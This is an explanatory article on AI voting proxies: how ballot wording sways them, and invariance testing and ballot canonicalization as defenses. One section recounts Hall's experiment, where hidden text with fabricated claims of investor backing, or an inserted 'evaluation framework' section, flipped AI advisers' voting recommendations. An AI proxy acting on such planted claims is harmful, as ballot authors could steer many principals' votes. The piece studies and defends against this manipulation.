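# Invariance testing and ballot canonicalization as defenses for AI voting proxies

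## AI proxies that infer a vote, and how ballots can steer them

An AI voting proxy is a computer system that votes on behalf of a person, called the principal, or tells them how to vote. Some proxies only carry out a fixed instruction, such as "always vote with the board". An *inferring proxy* votes on questions its principal never addressed, by predicting from other evidence how the principal would have voted. Advocates suggest using inferring proxies in shareholder meetings, online organisations and public referendums, where people face more ballots than they have time to read.

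An AI proxy's prediction of how a person would vote depends partly on the text of the ballot, so the ballot author has some influence over the vote. The ballot author is whoever drafts the question, decides what to bundle with it, or sets the order of votes. Invariance testing and ballot canonicalization are two defenses against that influence.

### From evidence to a vote

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, describe the process for investors in mutual funds. Fund managers normally vote the shares these investors own indirectly. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy from a menu, but few do. In a pilot by the fund company Vanguard, 2% of eligible investors took part. Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative instead.

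The system first collects evidence. It asks the investor for background information and for views on themes likely to come up, such as climate policy, with some open-ended questions so that the reasons come out too. It repeats this from time to time. When a ballot arrives, a language model receives the evidence together with the proposal and estimates how likely this investor is to approve. (The alternative is to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further, on people's past choices. That may raise accuracy, but a model that has only seen environmental votes may do badly on executive pay.) In slightly simplified notation, the proxy computes

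P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *p*)

where *x* is what the system knows about the investor's preferences, *p* is the proposal, and *y* = 1 means approval. The fund can round this probability to a yes or a no, or keep it as a fraction. It then weights each investor's result by the money invested and adds them up. Afterwards the investor gets a notice of the vote with the reasons for it, and can correct the proxy for next time.

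The principal supplies only one of the two inputs. The other, *p*, is formally a proposal that would have certain effects if it passed, but the model receives it as a string of words, and the same proposal can be worded in many ways. If one wording yields 0.48 and another 0.53, rounding turns them into opposite votes. A shift that small would not change the vote of a principal at 0.95, so mild rewording should matter mostly in close cases.

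In the version that prompts a model without fine-tuning it, all investors share one model and differ only in the evidence about them, so a phrase that raises the estimate for one will probably raise it for many. For example, 1,000 investors might have equal stakes, with 470 estimates above 0.50 and another 100 between 0.45 and 0.50. If the fund rounds each estimate to a vote, a phrase that adds 0.05 to every estimate lifts support from 47% to 57%. If the fund added up the unrounded estimates instead, the same phrase would raise support by at most five percentage points.

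Fulay and colleagues report no figures of their own on how accurately an AI proxy predicts an investor's votes. They propose to collect investors' real votes on existing proposals and compare them with the predictions. They also cite 2023 work by Small and colleagues, which found language models accurate at predicting a person's votes on new statements from that person's earlier votes.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests how accurately language models can predict a person's policy choices. The data come from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when 267 volunteers chose between random pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as age, education and political leaning, and then had the models predict the choices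 of the other half. The most accurate, LLaMA-2 7B, got 76.68% right and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 70.4%, where guessing would get about 50%. The training set showed each pair in both orders, because language models were already known to favour an option for its position in the text.

These are old models, and current ones may do better. A bigger limitation is that the models predicted how new people would choose among familiar proposals, while an inferring proxy has to predict how someone it already knows would vote on a new ballot. The results for pairs of policies from the same candidate's programme probably do apply to proxies. Party loyalty was no guide in those cases, and accuracy ranged from 65% to 77%. That is well above chance, but it leaves many votes on which the evidence about the principal is weak enough for the ballot's wording to sway the proxy.

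### Proxy IQ, Buterin's agents and standing instructions

The best-known AI system in corporate voting is JPMorgan's Proxy IQ. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the bank's asset-management arm had cut ties with ISS and Glass Lewis, the two firms that dominate the business of advising large investors on votes, and would rely solely on this internal AI platform. The switch is now complete. Erdoes (2026), in *Letter to Shareholders*, says the division has used its own system exclusively for U.S. votes since April 1, drawing on data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. (Reports often attach the figure of $7 trillion to Proxy IQ. That is the division's total client assets, bonds and money-market funds included, so the shares that carry U.S. votes must be worth a good deal less.)

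The word "solely" overstates the AI's role. Private Banker International reports that, according to an internal memo, Proxy IQ produces recommendations for portfolio managers. Banking Dive likewise calls it a tool to help make voting decisions. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) leave responsibility for votes with a designated administrator and the investment staff.

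Proxy IQ also isn't an inferring proxy in the strict sense, because the votes follow the firm's own guidelines and its staff's view of clients' interests rather than a prediction of what each client would want. The guidelines list clients who want votes inconsistent with the firm's policies as a potential conflict of interest. Still, the system analyses ballots written by people with a stake in the result. Some of the guidelines fix the vote in advance for a given type of proposal, which leaves little room for clever drafting to change it. The firm decides executive pay and environmental or social proposals case by case, so the reading of the text matters more for those.

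The personal AI agents that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in February 2026 are much closer to true inferring proxies. They would learn from a user's past actions and vote for that user in DAOs. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, runs on a blockchain and lets its members vote on decisions, often in proportion to the tokens they hold. Turnout is low and large holders dominate, and the agents are meant to help with both problems. In a forum post, *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, the developers of a rival design called BeTrueCore agree that these problems exist but object to a machine interpreting a voter's values when the voter could express them directly.

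Buterin's idea still appears to be a proposal. He runs a personal agent, which CoinGape's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin Builds Privacy-Focused AI Agent* (2026) described in October, but that project is designed to hide the user's identity from AI providers. He showed it searching for vegan restaurants in Tallinn, and the article doesn't mention voting.

A cruder kind of automated voting has official clearance in the United States. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, reports that in September 2026 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, approved a Tesla plan that lets small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. Any company may copy the plan. Clever wording in a proposal cannot steer these votes, because the system casts them without interpreting the proposal.

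The activist investor James McRitchie called the design one-sided. He would rather let people set standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. A person or a program would then have to infer whether a given proposal protects the climate, and the ballot's author could again influence that inference.

### Hall's experiment

After the news about Proxy IQ, the political scientist Andrew Hall built two AI advisers of his own. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he describes how he changed their votes.

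The first was a personal delegate running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Hall told it that in corporate governance he likes transparency, distrusts concentrated power, and dislikes proposals that put ideology in place of evidence. He then tried it on a Microsoft shareholder proposal asking the company to publish a report on the dangers its AI might pose to human rights. The proposal came during a controversy over the use of Microsoft's products in conflict zones. The delegate recommended voting no and gave a reason Hall recognised as his own, that the human-rights language covered a contested ideological matter outside the company's purview. When Hall added hidden text claiming that major investors and both advisory firms backed the proposal, the delegate changed its recommendation to yes.

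The second adviser imitated ISS. Hall wrote ISS's principles into the instructions of an older model, Sonnet 4, and compared its recommendations with ISS's on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, they agreed on over 90%, which means at most three disagreements. Agreement would probably be lower on unseen ballots, since Hall seems to have adjusted the instructions while watching the results on those same 35. Small changes in the instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" rather than "stakeholder accountability", also changed the agreement rate noticeably, so the wording of the principal's input affects recommendations too.

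Hall next tried to change this adviser's answers with visible text. A variety of reframings changed the baseline model's answers, but the answers of the model given ISS's principles were much harder to change. This fits the two-input picture, since a model with little information about its principal has to rely mostly on the ballot. Hall doesn't report how often either model's answers changed.

The recommendation did change on one proposal, which asked Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity, equity and inclusion efforts. ISS had opposed it, and the imitation did too at first, on the ground that it strayed into running the company. Hall then added a section headed as an evaluation framework, with claims that the subject was a priority for institutional investors and that major asset managers had publicly supported these ideas. The imitation switched to recommending support. Hall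 concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal, which has a regular format.

Both successful attacks added assertions. The altered Disney proposal seems to contain new information, and a person who cares what other investors think might reasonably change their vote because of it. The problem in the Microsoft case was that the delegate accepted fabricated claims as true. This is a real weakness, but it is different from voting two ways on two wordings of the same question, and Hall's examples are no evidence of how often that happens. He also describes no repeated runs on the identical text, so some of the change could in principle be sampling noise, the ordinary variation in a model's answers from one run to the next.

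His advice is broader than his examples. He asks AI companies to build tools that warn users when a small change in framing changes the AI's recommendation. He also advises anyone deploying these systems to tell them to focus on what a proposal would require the company to do and to discount claims about who supports it. For now, he would treat an AI as one adviser among several and not let it vote unsupervised.

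### A city ballot in four versions

An invented example gives cleaner cases than Hall's because nobody adds a claim to the ballot. A city asks its residents to vote on one measure that would (A) charge drivers $5 to enter the centre and (B) spend more on buses. The principal takes the bus to work and has grumbled about new charges before, but has never said anything about this plan. Here are the ballot and three variants (other versions meant to ask the same thing).

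| Version | What the proxy reads |
|---|---|
| Original | Shall the city charge drivers $5 to enter the centre and spend more on buses? |
| Reworded | Shall the city introduce a $5 fee for driving into the centre and increase its bus budget? |
| Reordered | Shall the city spend more on buses and charge drivers $5 to enter the centre? |
| Split | Question 1: Shall the city charge drivers $5 to enter the centre? Question 2: Shall the city spend more on buses? |

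If the proxy reliably votes no on the original and yes on the reordered version, the order of the two clauses has decided the vote, since neither the principal nor the plan changed. The split version is harder to judge because it lets the charge pass without the buses. A resident who would accept the charge only in exchange for better buses has an answer to the original measure but no settled answer to Question 1. How far such versions count as the same question depends on how one defines "same".

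The principal might personally say yes to a "fee" and no to a "charge". A proxy that predicted her vote perfectly would then change its vote with the noun, which would hardly be a prediction error. But Fulay and colleagues also describe the more ambitious aim of predicting how people would vote if they had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. Changing the noun should then matter very little, so trying to make a proxy insensitive to wording makes most sense under an aim like this.

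An invariance test gives the proxy several variants of a ballot and checks that its votes match, or reverse if a variant negates the question. Canonicalization rewrites every ballot into one standard, neutral form, so the proxy never sees the author's phrasing. Two simpler policies use neither variants nor rewriting. When the proxy is not sure enough of the principal's view, it casts no vote under an abstain rule and asks the principal under an ask rule.

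## When two ballots ask the same question

Invariance tests and programs that rewrite ballots into a standard form both need a rule for which ballots should get the same vote. "They mean the same" is too loose, because two ballots can match in one respect and differ in another.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Two statements are *logically equivalent* if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "At least 40% of city contracts go to local firms" is logically equivalent to "at most 60% of city contracts go to firms from elsewhere". Swapping the two halves of the measure on driving charges and buses also produces a logically equivalent measure, since "A and B" is true exactly when "B and A" is. Checking either equivalence takes no knowledge of the law or the city.

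Two ballots have the *same legal effect* if passing either would change the rules in the same way and rejecting either would leave the same rules in place. Suppose section 12 of a city's charter bans Sunday trading and does nothing else. "Shall the city repeal section 12 of its charter?" has the same legal effect as "Shall the city let shops open on Sundays?" The questions are not logically equivalent, because section 12 could have covered something else, such as parking.

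The reverse can also happen. A town might vote twice on "Shall the library receive $2 million?", once when rejection keeps last year's budget and once when rejection closes the library. The words are identical but the legal effect is not, and a sensible voter could vote no the first time and yes the second. (Splitting the city's measure into two questions changes the legal effect as well. With long legal texts, it can be very hard to prove that two versions have the same effect.)

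Two ballots are *informationally equivalent* if a reader learns the same things from either, including from the author's choice of words. The Sunday trading ballots fail this test badly, since only one mentions shops. Even the contract ballots may fail it. A voter who reads about a cap on firms from elsewhere may suspect that the author wants to keep them out, and may expect more restrictions to follow.

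### The argument for invariance

The argument that equivalent ballots should get the same vote has two premises:

1. A vote should depend only on what the measure would do.
2. Equivalent ballots would do the same thing.

The vote should therefore be the same on equivalent ballots. If "equivalent" means "having the same legal effect", premise 2 is true by definition, so any real dispute is about premise 1.

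In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) give the classic statement of the principle that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. They consider it more basic than most other rules of rational choice and note that theorists usually assume it without stating it. They also offer a test, under which two descriptions count as the same problem if the person deciding, who for a proxy is the principal, would see them that way on reflection.

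People often violate the invariance principle. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath, and others read that 10 of 100 die. The other figures were also given as either survival or deaths. Among those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, which kills nobody during treatment, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients.

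Few of these people, on reflection, would defend choosing a cancer treatment based on whether a table shows how many patients survive or how many die. If a proxy's votes change for a similar reason, the principle is a good reason to call the change an error.

### What a voter can learn from the wording

But Premise 1 is incomplete because voters rarely know everything a measure would do. They vote on what they believe it would do, and the wording can be evidence about its effects.

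*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) disputes the usual reading of framing experiments. It argues that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can reveal something. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". A listener may infer from "75% lean" that beef is usually less lean than this, and may reasonably think better of it. Sher and McKenzie conclude that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if the two descriptions are informationally equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them supports no inference relevant to the decision.

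Real ballots leak information in the same way. In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 8, which limited marriage to opposite-sex couples. *Are Ballot Titles Biased?* (Elmendorf and Spencer, 2013) quotes both the official label and the one the measure's backers wanted. The official label began by saying that the measure "eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry", while the backers' label said only that marriage between a man and a woman would be valid or recognized. Both labels describe the same amendment. But the state's supreme court had recognized same-sex marriage shortly before, and a voter who hadn't followed the news could learn only from the official label that the measure would take away an existing right.

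One reply is that ballot authors often want a particular result, so their choice of words is poor evidence. California's Proposition 39 of 2026, which would have required voters to show identification, is a good test case. *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026) gives both official descriptions. An early one began "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements". The attorney general's office later changed this to "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification".

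Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that the measure would or would not keep many eligible citizens from voting. Call the first possibility *D*, and let *w* be the fact that the title uses the word "prohibits". By Bayes' rule,

P(*D* | *w*) / P(not *D* | *w*) = [P(*D*) / P(not *D*)] × [P(*w* | *D*) / P(*w* | not *D*)]

A neutral official might write "prohibits" 80% of the time if *D* is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A voter who reads the word should then raise her estimate of *D* from 50% to 80%. An opponent of the measure might write "prohibits" 90% of the time in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the word gives her no reason to change her estimate.

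So the reply is right about an author who would use the same words whatever the measure did, but most authors have less freedom. If the opponent would write "prohibits" 90% of the time when *D* is true and 60% of the time when it is false, a voter who gave *D* a 50% chance should raise that to 60% after reading the word. Legal review can widen the difference between those two rates. California's attorney general is a partisan elected official, but the law requires a true and impartial statement, and opponents of a title can sue. Elmendorf and Spencer report that courts replaced "reforms" with "changes" in one label and "restricts" with "prohibits" in another. In August 2026 a judge upheld the Proposition 39 title as accurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge rejects challenge to California attorney general's description of voter ID measure* (2026). The judge rejected the argument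 by the measure's backers that people without identification could still vote and only the counting of their votes would be affected.

An author's interest may also shape the wording less than one would expect. Elmendorf and Spencer had students judge California ballot labels going back to 1974, about ten students per label, after reading a nonpartisan analysis of each measure. The students' judgments leaned in the direction expected if attorneys general slant labels for political gain, but not by enough to rule out chance. With so few judges per label, this is only weak evidence that attorneys general don't slant them, but a proxy that treated every official title as propaganda would go beyond the evidence. An author's bias can also be informative, since a principal who usually agrees with the attorney general could treat a hostile title as advice to vote no.

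A better reply is that proxies can read the whole measure. What a reader learns from a title depends on what she already knows. A busy voter may learn from the word "eliminates" that a right exists, but a proxy given the full amendment and the current law already has that information. Two titles that tell the voter different things may therefore be nearly informationally equivalent for the proxy. They won't always be, because a title may reflect an official's knowledge of practical effects that appear in neither the measure nor current law.

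Premise 1 therefore needs to say that a vote should depend only on what the voter expects the measure to do, given all the evidence, including the ballot's wording. The argument then requires the same vote when two ballots have the same legal effect and are informationally equivalent to the reader. When only the legal effect is the same, a changed vote may be an error or a reasonable response to new information.

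### Bermúdez's defense of framing effects

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in *Frame It Again*, rejects even the amended principle. He argues that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe it. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon his fleet. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his people, and prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, yet he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be rational because each description brings out real reasons that the other hides. Political examples include "estate tax" and "death tax", or "gun control" and "gun safety".

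Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that this confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon likes one aspect of the sacrifice and hates another, which is an ordinary trade-off, and he has not yet decided how he ranks the act as a whole. The objection seems right for voting. "Estate tax" and "death tax" name the same tax, so a legislature cannot enact one without the other, and a voter who finds both descriptions compelling still has to cast one vote or abstain.

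Even if Bermúdez is right, his argument does little to justify a proxy whose vote changes with the title. The people he defends have both descriptions in mind and know that they describe one thing. A proxy that reads "death tax" and votes no, but would have voted yes on "estate tax", has considered only one of them. Anyone persuaded by Bermúdez should want the proxy to consider both descriptions before voting, and it would then have the same information whichever one the ballot's author picked.

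### A threshold vote in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 AI models to choose between options A and B in an imaginary vote. They used two texts that they call logically equivalent, and report that the wording had a very large effect on how the models voted.

In the first text, every living human must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if less than 50% of people choose B. In the second text, those who choose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. Each model answered each text 20 times, for a total of 1,640 answers per text. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first text and 68.8% of answers to the second.

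Excluding refusals and other unusable answers, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%. With 20 answers per model and a low-randomness setting, sampling noise cannot explain such a gap. Anthropic's Claude models chose A in every usable answer to the first text and B in every usable answer to the second. DeepSeek's models moved only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance.

The claimed equivalence is not quite exact. Wang and Zhang check it with a table in which everyone survives if at least half choose B. That fits the first text, where choosing B is deadly only if fewer than 50% choose it. The second text says what happens if more than half choose A or more than half choose B, but not what happens in an exact tie. It also omits the statement that every living human must choose. An exact tie among billions of voters will practically never happen, so the missing tie outcome can hardly explain the result.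 But it shows how easily two short texts meant to be logically identical can differ.

The wording's effect on expectations matters more. Choosing A is always safe for the chooser, while choosing B is safe only if enough others do too, and the reason to choose B is to help save the others who did. Whether B is noble or a pointless risk therefore depends on what the voter expects others to do. The first text emphasizes the danger of choosing B, while the second presents B as the option under which everyone survives. A reader who assumes that everyone else sees the same text has good reason to expect more B votes under the second.

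In a population that voted as the models did, B would get about 5% under the first text, and everyone who chose it would die. Under the second, B would get about 77% and nobody would die. A voter who cared about others and predicted both results correctly could reasonably choose A under the first text and B under the second.

The models may have reasoned this way, or they may simply have reacted to the friendlier phrase, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Telling the models what share of people had already chosen B would be a better test, because the wording could then no longer change the share they expected. The gap between the two texts was smaller when the model's reasoning was switched on (B got 0.3% under the first and 25.4% under the second) than when it was off (5.4% and 81.1%). This is only a hint, since Wang and Zhang present the comparison as exploratory and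 the two groups of answers may come from different mixes of models.

On most ordinary ballots, voters have less reason to care what others will do. A $5 driving charge, for example, has the same effect whether it passes with 51% or 90%. The models also were not voting on anyone's behalf, since the prompt asked what they would choose if they were a living person. The gap of 64.5 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of how much rewording would change the votes of a proxy that knows something about the person it votes for.

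### How much wording moves human voters

Wording also affects the human voters whom proxies are supposed to predict. Proposition 39 failed in November 2026, and its chief backer, Carl DeMaio, blames partly the title and partly a bad year for Republicans, according to KALW's *Voter ID ballot measure falls short* (2026). The political scientist Thad Kousser points to voters' worry that eligible people would be kept from voting, which might have come from the title or existed anyway. Nobody can rerun the election with the other title, so the best evidence comes from surveys that give different wordings to randomly chosen groups.

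Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan ran an experiment on a national sample of American adults. As Elmendorf and Spencer describe it, some people saw a measure's official label and others saw a plausible alternative. Changing the label moved support by eight percentage points on a same-sex marriage ban and on an anti-abortion measure, but made no difference on a school bond. When people also saw endorsements from interest groups, the effect fell by about half. Effects might be smaller in an actual election with a busy campaign, because the sample included people who don't vote and real voters usually have other sources of information.

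Other experiments find shifts of similar size. In *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, Hastings and Cann (2014) showed people a marriage measure under one of two headings. According to The Journalist's Resource, about 39% voted yes under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" and slightly more than 50% under "Protect Marriage". In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues tested different wordings for five policies on minority rights. Wording that appealed to people's attachment to the status quo shifted the vote by 5 to 8 points, with the largest shifts among the least informed.

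Wording seems to matter most to people who know least, as one would expect if they were learning from it. But people with weak opinions are also easier to sway, so the pattern doesn't settle how much of the effect is reasonable. Some of the effect is clearly unreasonable. The University of Florida's *Yes, No, or No Idea?* describes experiments in which people were more likely to support low-profile measures from real ballots when the measures were written in easier words. They apparently mistook ease of reading for approval of the proposal, an error a proxy has no reason to copy.

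The largest shift comes from a case where voters had good reason to change their vote. California's Proposition 58 of 2016 restored bilingual education by repealing the core of the earlier Proposition 227. Its official label began with "English proficiency" and did not mention the repeal. In *Politics and the English Language in California*, Citrin, Levy and Wong found 68% support among registered voters who saw this label. Support was 30% among those who instead read that the measure would repeal the English-only requirement, and 38% among those who also read an argument for each side. A repeat late in the campaign found 69% support among voters who saw the label and 46% among those who read about the repeal and both arguments. The measure passed with 74% of the vote.

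Both descriptions were of the same measure, so the legal effect was identical, but only one disclosed the repeal. If an invariance test gave these two descriptions to a proxy that had read nothing else, the test would count a sensible change of vote as a flip. A proxy with the full text of Proposition 58 would not have this reason to change its vote, since the text stated the repeal explicitly.

### When the principal's own vote would change

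A proxy for the principal who would vote yes on a "fee" and no on a "charge" could predict the vote she would cast on the ballot as written. One can check that prediction against votes she actually casts, and the proxy doesn't replace her with a wiser person the designer imagined. But this approach lets the ballot's author influence the result through wording, because it changes the proxy's vote for her and for every other principal who shares her weakness.

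Tversky and Kahneman's appeal to reflection suggests that the proxy could instead predict how she would vote after seeing both versions and learning that they have the same legal effect. She might decide that the noun is irrelevant and settle on one answer, which the proxy should then give under either wording. Or she might explain that "charge" made her think the money would go into the general budget, whereas a "fee" would pay for roads. The proxy can check that belief against the measure's text. If the money goes to the same place either way, she no longer has that reason to change her vote.

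She might also stay undecided, like Agamemnon. The proxy would then have no settled preference to predict, and a confident vote would only reflect the author's choice of word. Abstaining or asking her makes the most sense in this case.

Predicting a reflective vote is harder than predicting an actual one, partly because the wording of past ballots affected the evidence about the principal. A Californian who voted yes on Proposition 58 may have wanted bilingual education, or she may have wanted children to learn English and never noticed the repeal. A proxy that learns from her voting record can't distinguish these cases without knowing which wording she read and what else she knew at the time.

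## How an invariance test works

An invariance test compares a proxy's votes with one another. A tester cannot mark each vote right or wrong, because nobody can look up the correct vote on a ballot that the principal has never considered.

Software engineers have long faced the same difficulty, which they call the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to find errors without one. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains the idea with a program that squares numbers. A number and its negative have the same square, so if the program gives different results for 48,713 and −48,713, a tester can tell that it is faulty without knowing the correct answer.

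A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind. If *f* is the program, the rule has the form

R(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ S(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

If inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand in relation R, the outputs *f*(*x*₁) and *f*(*x*₂) must stand in relation S. For a proxy, the inputs are ballots and the outputs are its votes, with the evidence about the principal held fixed. When R is "these ballots have the same legal effect and give the proxy the same information", S is "the votes are the same". When R is "a yes on one ballot has the effect of a no on the other", S is "the votes are opposite". If R holds and S fails, at least one of the votes must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

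The procedure has five steps:

1. Write variants of the ballot.
2. Check that each variant is equivalent to the original (or an exact negation of it), and discard the rest.
3. Run the proxy several times on every version.
4. Compare how often it votes yes on each.
5. Decide whether any difference is large enough to matter.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a shorter standard procedure in which testers generate inputs, transform them, run the program and check the relation. Testing a language model on ballots requires the extra steps because rewording can change the meaning of a ballot question, and the model's answer can vary between runs due to sampling noise.

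A developer can run the test on a batch of old ballots before releasing a proxy, and the proxy can run it on each new ballot before voting.

### Sampling noise

Suppose a proxy votes yes 70% of the time on every wording of a ballot. The wording has no effect on it at all. But if a tester runs it once on the original and once on a variant, the votes will differ whenever one is yes and the other no, which happens with probability

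2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

A test that runs each version once would therefore report a flip in 42% of pairs. The rate would be 9.5% for a proxy that votes yes 95% of the time and 50% for one that votes yes half the time, so noise distorts the results most on close ballots.

A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks words. Setting it to zero removes much of the noise, but *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that variation between runs persists. In close votes, this setting can also make a tiny effect of wording look like a complete reversal, because a model that always picks the more likely word in effect rounds its leaning to a yes or a no.

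Commercial chatbots sometimes change their voting advice when the question stays the same. For *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026) of the communications firm Kekst CNC studied 49 contested shareholder votes from 2023 to 2025. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity the same prompt on three different days and asked each to back management, the activist investor or a split between them. In 38% of the contests, a model's vote changed at least once.

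The 38% figure seems to count a contest if any of the four chatbots changed its recommendation. If so, the rate for each chatbot was lower, at about 11% of contests if all four were equally changeable and changed independently. Some of the changes also weren't strictly sampling noise, because the chatbots cited different sources from one search to the next even though the prompt was identical. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of wording should give the proxy a fixed set of documents.

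*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured noise and wording effects separately. Four models answered about 400 factual and mathematical questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, with five runs per wording. Two answers disagreed if one was right and the other wrong. On one set of questions, answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B disagreed in 6.6% of pairs when the wording stayed the same and in 17.2% when it changed. Different wordings produced more disagreement than repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of one set right, which left little room for variation.

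These two rates also show how far the wording moved the model. Let *a* be the chance of a given answer under one wording and *b* the chance under another. Two runs on different wordings disagree with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Two runs on the same wording disagree, averaged over both wordings, with probability *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

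(*a* − *b*)²

For Qwen-3 8B, the difference is 10.6 percentage points. The square root of 0.106 is about 0.33, so a change of wording typically moved the model's chance of a correct answer by roughly 33 points. The average probably combines many questions where the wording made no difference with a few where it decided the answer.

A study that runs each wording only once cannot separate the effect of the wording from run-to-run noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in models' scores into question difficulty, the effect of the prompt and run-to-run noise, and treats its figure for the prompt as an upper bound.

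### How many runs a ballot needs

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) argue for comparing sets of answers instead of single pairs. Their method handles free text by scoring how similar the answers are, but for yes-or-no votes it is enough to count them.

Suppose the proxy votes yes in 14 of 20 runs on the original ballot and in 6 of 20 on a variant. The tester pools all 40 votes, splits them at random into two groups of 20, records the difference in yes votes, and repeats this thousands of times. If the wording had no effect, the real result would be like any other random split. Only about 2.6% of splits produce a gap of eight or more yes votes in either direction, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

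The number of runs needed depends on the gap the tester wants to detect. If the proxy votes yes at rate *a* on the original and *b* on the variant, each version needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

runs. The value 1.96 limits false alarms from noise to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. For yes rates of 70% and 50%, the formula gives about 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or 91 runs after rounding up.

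| Yes rates on original and variant | Runs per version with one variant | Runs per version with ten variants |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 21 | 35 |
| 70% and 50% | 91 | 154 |
| 70% and 60% | 354 | 600 |

The last column is higher because each of the ten comparisons could produce a false alarm through noise. If each has a 5% risk, a proxy that ignores wording completely could fail at least one comparison up to 40% of the time. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons. Each comparison then has to meet a threshold of 0.5%, so the split of 14 against 6 no longer counts as evidence of an effect. Detecting a gap between 70% and 50% on any of ten variants takes 154 runs on each of 11 versions, or 1,694 runs for a single ballot.

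The test needs fewer runs if the proxy reports its estimated probability of a yes rather than just a vote, because a number such as 0.48 or 0.53 carries more information than a yes or a no. The estimates may still vary from run to run, so one run per version would not be enough.

With enough runs, a tester can also detect differences that may be too small to matter, such as a proxy voting yes 92% of the time on one wording and 90% on another. If the proxy casts the majority vote of 21 runs, it will vote yes on both wordings almost every time. Majority voting also reduces noise. For the proxy that votes yes 70% of the time, two single runs disagree in 42% of cases, while two majorities of 21 runs disagree in about 5%. The tester should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, and pay most attention to gaps where the yes rate is above 50% on one wording and below 50% on the other.

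Testing a batch of ballots before release takes far fewer runs per ballot. Two runs on each version of 1,000 ballots are enough to estimate the average noise and the average effect of wording, using the subtraction above. They would show whether the proxy is generally sensitive to wording, but not on which ballots.

### False alarms from bad variants

Running a test more times does not fix a variant that changes the question. Someone rewriting the city's driving measure might replace "charge drivers $5 to enter the centre" with "charge drivers $5 to drive in the centre". The new version also charges residents who drive only within the centre. A principal might support one charge and oppose the other, so a proxy that votes differently on the two versions may be right both times.

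If each of ten variants independently has a 5% chance of such a mistake, there is a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance that all ten are sound. About 40% of ballots would then have at least one bad variant.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 relations, such as paraphrasing a text or adding an irrelevant sentence, to three models in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the expected relation in 18% of the tests. The researchers reviewed a sample of these failures by hand (937 according to the paper's introduction, 967 according to its results section) and judged 62% to be real errors and the rest false alarms.

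The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. One program that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile". Other false alarms arose because the software treated two phrasings of the same answer as different answers. That problem hardly arises with yes-or-no votes, and nobody would test a proxy with misspellings that bad, so the share of false alarms in a well-made ballot test could be well below 38%. The sample also gave rare and common types of failure equal weight, so 38% is a poor estimate of the share among all failures.

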